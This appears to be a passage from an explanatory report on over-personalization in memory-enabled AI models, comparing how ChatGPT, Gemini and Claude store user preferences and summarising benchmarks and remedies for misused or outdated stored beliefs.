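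Comments on specific items may be more useful than general descriptions. *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* (2025) gave language models a person's past reviews and asked them to predict that person's other ratings. The models did about as well as matrix factorization, a standard form of collaborative filtering. Reviews of specific items improved predictions more than general self-descriptions did. That comparison is a little unfair to the self-descriptions, because a language model wrote them from the reviews in under 300 characters each. Reviewers have also already tried the item, while a user explaining a dinner pick hasn't had the dinner yet.

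People can predict their own reactions fairly well. Chen and colleagues studied forecasts from MovieLens, a film recommendation site that asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. In 551 cases, the member rated the film at least a day later. These forecasts had a correlation of 0.69 with the later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders that the researchers trained. Adding a member's forecast to all the data the recommenders used reduced the average squared error by 26%.

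A member's earlier forecasts about other films couldn't replace their forecast for a given film, even when the researchers gave more weight to similar films. A person's expectation of one film therefore includes information that a summary of their past expectations lacks. For instance, they may have disliked the trailer or heard about the film from a friend. Even with a perfect record of a user's general tastes, a restaurant assistant would presumably still have less information than the user about whether a particular place will suit them.

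Given two films that a member later rated differently, the member's own forecasts ranked them correctly 72% of the time and the trained recommenders 64 to 67%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The 551 forecasts are a small and selective sample, because they cover only members who answered, then watched the film and rated it. Members ignored 98.8% of the three million prompts, so developers will still have to learn mostly from behaviour.

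All of these methods assume that the user already has a preference to discover. *Beyond expert users* (2026) instead models shoppers who form preferences about features while they talk to an assistant. Similarly, someone who has never eaten Thai food has no lasting taste for it when they pick a Thai restaurant, but may have one by the end of dinner. Whether they go back is then much better evidence of a lasting preference than their first pick.

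## How assistants with memory over-read past choices

In the previous section, picking the Thai place once raised the probability that the user has a lasting taste for Thai food to only 38%. Chat assistants with memory usually store what they learn as text, such as "likes Thai food", without a probability. A weak guess can then influence later answers as strongly as a well-supported fact. This is one form of over-personalization, which means using a stored belief about the user where it is irrelevant, outdated or poorly supported.

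### From a click to "likes Thai food"

Suppose the user opened the Thai place because a visiting friend loves Thai food. An assistant could turn that click into a fixed belief as follows:

1. A language model summarises the evening as "likes Thai food".
2. The assistant saves the sentence, but not the friend's visit, the other four restaurants or the number of picks.
3. A month later, the user asks where to take a client for lunch. The memory system looks for stored sentences with a similar meaning, finds this one and adds it to the model's input.
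4. The model recommends three Thai restaurants.

At step 4, the model can't distinguish one click from ten years of weekly Thai dinners, because both could produce the same sentence. If the client lunch ends up at a Thai restaurant, the assistant may record that as more evidence for a taste it had assumed.

Developers can't simply skip the summary and the search. Google notes that one person's emails and photos alone often exceed the million tokens Gemini 3 can process at once, so its system has to select what to include. But similarity of meaning is a poor guide to what belongs in an answer. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help them sleep. The memory system retrieves the preference because it and the request both concern music, and the assistant suggests fast tracks.

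### What ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude remember

The table below compares three assistants, based on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* (as of late October 2026), Google's help page for Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature (March 2026), and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* (August 2026).

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| What memory can draw on | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files, connected apps such as Gmail | Past chats, Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube history, saved data from Search, Maps and Shopping | Chats, and tasks the user gives Claude in its Cowork feature |
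| What users can see | A summary that may omit details, and sources under some answers | Which apps are connected, and past chats | Every stored topic, in full |
| How users can correct it | Edit the summary, or tell ChatGPT | Tell Gemini, or disconnect an app | Edit or delete a topic, or tell Claude |
| What can remain after deleting a chat | A separate saved memory | The same information in a connected app | Memories made from that chat |

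Gemini uses behaviour most directly. On its product page, Google promises recommendations based on "your tastes and past picks". OpenAI and Anthropic don't list clicks on recommended links among their sources for memory, but behaviour can still reach memory through a chat. For example, ChatGPT could learn of a pick from the user's reply or from a booking confirmation in a connected Gmail account.

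OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once said they like Thai food. ChatGPT may take this into account when the user later asks what to have for lunch. Such a statement is better evidence than a click, but it may be years old.

None of the three companies explains in these help pages whether its assistant records how often a user chose something, what else was available or how confident the assistant is. Google warns that Gemini can misread behaviour. For example, Gemini might assume from hundreds of photos taken at a golf course that the user loves golf, when the user is there because of a son. Google suggests telling Gemini "I don't like golf". That would stop the golf recommendations, but an assistant that stored only this correction would still not know why the user spends so much time at golf courses.

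Claude doesn't store sensitive topics such as health, religion and politics unless the user turns that on. Memory itself is on by default for individual accounts, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Rules about sensitive topics need to cover inferences as well as statements, since repeatedly choosing halal restaurants could suggest a user's religion even if the user never mentions it.

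### Five ways to misuse a memory

*PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the first four errors in this table. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for the fifth, which the table illustrates with the dinner example.

| Error | What the user had said or done | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported inference | Skipped an expensive trip to Las Vegas, and later said budget was no concern for a child's birthday | Kept the party cheap because the user had skipped the trip |
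| Irrelevant use | Refused to see tribute acts at concerts | Brought up this rule when recommending a restaurant for an anniversary |
| Mild preference as the main criterion | Needed private one-on-one sessions, and preferred female practitioners "if possible" | Put the practitioner's gender first in an urgent search for a dermatologist |
| Outdated use | Insisted on online courses, then accepted hybrid ones when working hours became regular | Considered only online courses |
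| Repetition | Liked Thai food | Mentioned it in answers about a cookbook, a holiday and a birthday present |

The Las Vegas error is the closest to over-reading a restaurant pick. The user may have skipped the trip because of work or illness, so the assistant's belief was doubtful from the start. In the other examples, the assistant correctly remembers something the user said but uses it in the wrong way. Better inference from behaviour would help with the Las Vegas case but wouldn't stop an assistant from bringing up concerts in a conversation about restaurants.

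The courses example also shows why strong wording is a poor guide to what currently matters. The user called the online requirement "non-negotiable" but later mentioned the change casually, so a summary that kept the most emphatic statement would keep the outdated one.

### What happens when developers add memory

Hu and colleagues compared the same assistants with and without memory. They used long conversations from the existing LoCoMo dataset and treated one speaker in each as the user. Language models wrote 1,700 test questions for 20 users, and human reviewers checked them. Some questions are unrelated to the user's interests, as when someone who often discusses cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. Others test whether the assistant gives nearly the same answer to different questions, or agrees with a false claim because it fits the user's profile.

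Adding memory lowered the assistants' scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. The more elaborate memory systems, which build summaries or structured profiles of the user, generally did worse than a simple system that retrieves similar passages. GPT-4o-mini scored 83.1 out of 100 without memory, 56.0 with simple retrieval, and 40.5 with the worst of the more elaborate systems.

The comparison somewhat favours assistants without memory. An assistant with no information about the user can't mention the user's cooking in an answer about HTTP, so it gets almost full marks on such questions. The repetition score, used for about half the questions, also penalises similar answers even when similarity is appropriate. Still, the systems with memory often failed to leave out irrelevant memories. On the unrelated questions, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 99.9 to 38.0 with the worst system.

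Part of the problem was that the memory systems retrieved entries even when none were relevant. The models then gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Attention is a number inside the model that affects how much each piece of text influences the next word. High attention to a memory doesn't prove that it caused an error, but it fits the pattern in the answers.

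Feng and colleagues tested the judgment more directly with a benchmark called RPEval. Each item pairs a request with a stored preference, and the model has to choose one of three roles for it:

- Ignore: the preference shouldn't affect the answer.
- Support: the answer can include it alongside other suggestions.
- Dominate: the answer has to follow it.

If a user likes Thai food, an assistant should ignore that preference when asked to "explain my tax bill," might use it to support its answer to "where should we eat on Friday?", and could let it dominate when asked to "book my usual kind of place." The final test set has 953 items that people had checked.

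When the right choice was to ignore the preference, people chose correctly 86% of the time. The four models did so 6% to 38% of the time, even though their instructions included a reminder to judge whether each preference applied. GPT-5 scored 12%. With several preferences at once, people judged every one correctly in 73% of cases, while the models did so in 2% to 6%.

Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. Their results only partly support this, because Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model they tested, scored lowest.

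### Why a correct judgment doesn't prevent the error

In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, models seem unable to tell when a preference is irrelevant. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) found in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* that newer models can often tell, but stop acting on this judgment when they also have to write an answer.

Four models labeled each preference "apply" or "suppress". They correctly suppressed 74% to 81% of RPEval's stated preferences that didn't apply, far more than in the earlier test. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because this test used different models and two labels instead of three.

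The gap between judging and answering was largest on another benchmark, BenchPreS. Gemma-4-31B correctly labelled 99% of the preferences it should suppress, but when Jang and colleagues asked it only to answer the request, a judge gave its answers 9.44 out of 10 for how much they reflected those preferences.

In the next experiment, each model labeled the preferences and then wrote an answer in the same response. Having to answer afterwards often made the labels worse. Ministral-3-8B's rate of correct suppression on BenchPreS, for example, fell from 84% to 19%. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, models more often chose the wrong label and followed it than chose the right label and ignored it.

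To explain this, Jang and colleagues borrowed an idea from the psychology of perception, signal detection theory. It separates how well someone can tell two cases apart from how much they lean towards one response. For each preference, they calculated a score from the model's own probabilities:

$$s = \log P(\text{apply}) - \log P(\text{suppress})$$

The model applies a preference if its score $s$ is above zero. Suppose a relevant preference scores 3 and an irrelevant one scores −1. If having to write an answer adds 2 to every score, they become 5 and 1, and the model applies both. It still ranks the relevant preference higher, so subtracting 2 from each score corrects the mistake. If the model could no longer tell the two apart, subtracting the same amount from both scores would not help.

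The measurements fitted the first explanation. An instruction to write an answer moved the scores towards "apply" but largely preserved the ranking. Subtracting one number, estimated from separate examples, reduced the use of irrelevant preferences with little loss of relevant ones.

Simply making the model decide before it answers also helped. On BenchPreS, this cut Gemma's score for using irrelevant preferences from 9.44 to 1.83, but it also lowered its score for using relevant ones from 8.23 to 6.81.

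These experiments are useful to a developer whose assistant brings up Thai food in the wrong conversations. They don't help if the user never liked Thai food, because the model takes the stored preference as given and decides only whether it fits the request.

### Inferring preferences from real behaviour

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the whole process by which an assistant forms beliefs about a user from their behaviour. It starts with 200 synthetic users from a Meta dataset, which pools and resamples the activity of real social media users with similar interests. Their histories contain more than a million events over 30 days, and nearly 64% of those events are skips.

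A language model proposed up to three possible preferences for each informative event. The researchers kept a preference only if other events supported it, counting 1 point for an explicit action such as a like and 0.5 for an implicit one such as watching a video for a long time. A long-term preference needed 20 points from explicit evidence or 50 from implicit evidence, which meant 20 explicit events or 100 implicit ones. A short-term interest needed only 3 points.

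By this standard, one click on a Thai restaurant would not be nearly enough. The thresholds suit a social media feed, where people react to thousands of posts a month, but they would be far too high for a restaurant assistant, which might take years to collect 100 picks.

The researchers also built simulated chats, calendars and messages around each history and gave assistants tasks to do for these users. Even the best configuration scored 53.7% overall. One task was to rank 16 posts so that the one the user would soon engage with came near the top, and scores on it ranged from 25 to 35 out of 100. This task is especially informative because its rankings are scored against what the user later did. For many of the other tasks, the correct answer depends on preferences that a language model inferred and no user confirmed.

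Memory had mixed effects on over-personalization here. GPT-5.5 scored 75.4% on avoiding it when it could read the user's full history and 71.0% when it had a short written memory instead. Gemini-3.5-Flash scored 57.0% with the full history and 69.9% with the written memory. Giving a model the original events instead of a summary therefore doesn't always help it avoid over-personalization. These results don't contradict Hu and colleagues, who compared memory with having no personal information at all.

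### Ignoring a preference that matters

An assistant that forgot everything would never over-personalize, but it would fail to use memories that matter. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who has repeatedly said that her daughter has a severe peanut allergy. When she asks whether her daughter could use a gym's nutrition station, the assistant recommends it without mentioning nuts. In another example, the user wants an Android-compatible gift for under $80. The assistant remembers that the gift must work with Android but suggests devices costing $129 to $249.

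Their benchmark tests whether language models can judge how other assistants use memory, which matters because researchers often use such models to score personalization. Each of its 403 scenarios has one appropriate answer and one with a deliberate error. The judge decides whether an answer uses the user's information appropriately, too little or too much.

In a sample of 100 scenarios, two people each recognised 94.4% of the answers that ignored something important, while the best model with published results recognised 63.9%. Across the whole benchmark, the models labelled 26.6% of such answers as using too much personal information. A developer who relied on these labels might make an assistant more cautious about using personal information when it was already ignoring the user's needs.

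People were much less reliable at recognising overuse. They caught 50% and 62.5% of those errors, while one model, Kimi K2.5, caught 70% but also wrongly flagged 26% of the good answers. How much personalization is too much may therefore be partly a matter of taste. The models were also worst at detecting answers that gave a mild preference too much weight, catching 11% to 43% of them in the full benchmark.

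The tests differ in whether a preference has to come from behaviour and in how they treat this opposite error:

| Test | Does it require inference from behaviour? | How it counts ignoring a real preference |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | No, it uses facts from conversations | Not in the main score; a separate memory test covers it |
| Feng and colleagues | No, though some versions hide preferences in past dialogue | As a wrong role, and as "under-personalization" in written answers |
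| Jang and colleagues | No, they reuse existing sets of preferences | With a separate score for following relevant preferences |
| Liu and colleagues | In 28% of scenarios, from a choice, rejection or comparison | As one of three error families, with 130 scenarios |
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes, from likes, skips and other activity | Through lower scores on tasks where personalization would help |

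Most of the evidence on over-personalization is therefore about assistants misusing preferences that users stated. Far less is known about how often assistants wrongly infer a preference from something a user did.

### Asking or assuming

An assistant that isn't sure of a preference can ask. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies when people want it to. In one example, a user says she prefers savoury food, later mentions exploring local bakeries, and eventually says she has come to enjoy sweet things. Her old preference is uncertain after the bakery remark and out of date after the last one.

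The researchers showed annotators 500 dialogues in five languages and asked which kind of reply they preferred. Three people judged each dialogue.

| Reply | Preference established | Preference uncertain | Preference revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the old preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Ask an open question | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Check whether it still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
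| Offer options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Adjust to the new evidence | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

People rarely wanted the assistant to ask a question when the answer was clear, or to act on a preference that was in doubt. Eight language models acted mainly on a user's old preference in 59% of their answers when it was uncertain, and in 52% when the user had revised it. In uncertain cases, the models chose an acceptable reply 82% of the time when offered four options, but wrote an acceptable one only 37% of the time. Jang and colleagues found a similar gap between judging a preference and writing an answer.

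Five prompting methods, including giving models an accurate record of the user's preferences, didn't reliably close the gap. Training with a reward based on people's choices worked better. Compared with standard fine-tuning, it reduced the loss of acceptable answers by about a third for unfamiliar kinds of users and conversations.

The annotators judged other people's conversations, so they didn't have to answer the questions they approved of. A user who gets a question before every dinner recommendation may soon prefer an assistant that guesses.

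Suppose $p$ is the probability that a user has a taste for Thai food, and asking them about it causes 1 unit of annoyance. Filling the list with Thai restaurants causes 5 units if they don't have the taste, and ignoring it causes 2 if they do. The expected annoyance is then $5(1-p)$ for assuming the taste, $2p$ for ignoring it and 1 for asking, so asking is best when $p$ is between 0.5 and 0.8.

| Probability of a taste for Thai food | Assume it | Ignore it | Ask |
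|---|---|---|---|
| 38% (after one pick) | 3.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 61% (after two independent picks) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1 |

With these invented penalties, asking is best between 50% and 80%. After one pick, the assistant should recommend restaurants as usual without asking. But if the penalty for ignoring a food allergy is 100 instead of 2, asking is better than ignoring it whenever the probability is above 1%. Asking is also more useful when the assistant can use the answer on many later evenings.

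When recommending restaurants, an assistant can often do better by offering a mix of options than by asking what the user wants. It can include one Thai place among five, without assuming the user wants Thai food, and see which one they pick. A wrong guess barely inconveniences the user, and their choice gives the assistant evidence about whether they like Thai food.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

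Storing the original event would let an assistant revise a belief later. Instead of "likes Thai food", it could store "picked a Thai restaurant once from one list of five, on a Friday, with a friend visiting". The argument for this is strong, because no later step can recover details that the summary dropped, but there is little direct evidence. Jiang and colleagues added event counts to two models' memories, and the models' scores for avoiding over-personalization changed by less than one point. But the counts were for sensitive events, such as an illness or a breakup, and the right response was usually not to mention them, however often they appeared, so the experiment didn't test whether counts help a model distinguish one Thai dinner from twenty.

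Limiting a belief to its setting addresses a different mistake. Liu and colleagues describe a user who rents out a holiday home and never gives refunds for holiday bookings. When she asks, as a customer, whether to check a restaurant's cancellation policy for Christmas Eve, the assistant brings up her own refund policy. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, and ChatGPT offers a similar option, so keeping her rental business in a project would prevent this. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports testing how much separate memory reduces over-personalization. Projects are also too coarse to help with the Thai pick, since the user would probably ask about both Friday dinner with a friend and Tuesday lunch with a client in ordinary chats.

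There is better evidence for letting stored interests expire. *PersonaMem-v3* included tasks set after a short-term interest, such as planning a cruise, had ended. GPT-5.5 used the outdated interest in 51.4% of answers with Mem0, a commercial system that stores short facts and retrieves the most similar ones, and in 25.7% with a written memory that the model kept revising. The two systems differ in other ways too, but an isolated fact gives a model little indication that the cruise is over. A stored interest in a trip should at least include the trip's date.

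Expiring everything quickly would be a mistake. In the same data, 77% of the sustained interests that Jiang and colleagues traced kept recurring, 13% faded and 8% were emerging. Those figures leave out interests too brief to trace, and they cover only 30 days, so they can't show how many interests last for years.

Filtering memories just before the model answers has had modest results. Hu and colleagues tried five methods, such as reminding the model to check relevance or compressing the retrieved memories. With GPT-4o-mini, some improved the over-personalization score by up to 20% but reduced performance on an ordinary memory test by up to 8.5%. The gentler methods preserved memory performance but improved the over-personalization score by at most 6.7%.

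Feng and colleagues' method, RP-Reasoner, also considers how the user worded the request. For a request $q$, stored memories $m$ and a possible intent $i$, it uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(i \mid m, q) \propto P(q \mid i, m) \times P(i \mid m)$$

Suppose the assistant believes that a user with a taste for Thai food wants it on 40% of evenings. When they want Thai food, they ask only for "a restaurant" 20% of the time and otherwise mention Thai food. On the other evenings, they have no particular food in mind and ask for "a restaurant" 90% of the time. After a request for "a restaurant", the chance that they want Thai food falls to 0.4 × 0.2 / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9), or about 13%, because they probably would have mentioned Thai food if it mattered.

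The method fixed nearly 80% of a set of bad answers from a large commercial assistant, but its reasoning could become less reliable as people get used to assistants that remember. If users leave out "Thai" 80% of the time because they expect the assistant to remember it, the same calculation gives 37%.

Visible, editable profiles let users correct mistakes that no automatic method would find, such as a wrong guess about why they have so many photos of golf courses. Claude's list of topics is the easiest to check because it shows everything stored. ChatGPT's summary may leave things out, and its "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references without deleting the source. To remove something from Gemini, a user has to delete the chats that contain it and disconnect the app it came from. Gemini can also regenerate an answer without personalization, so users can see what difference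 their data made.

None of these companies reports how many people inspect their profiles. Very few users press even a thumbs-up button, so most wrong beliefs will probably stay in memory if correcting them requires a visit to the settings page. An assistant could instead show a belief when it uses it. For example, it could put a note beside a list of restaurants that reads "Includes a Thai place because you picked one in March", with a button to remove that reason. The user could then correct the belief while choosing dinner.
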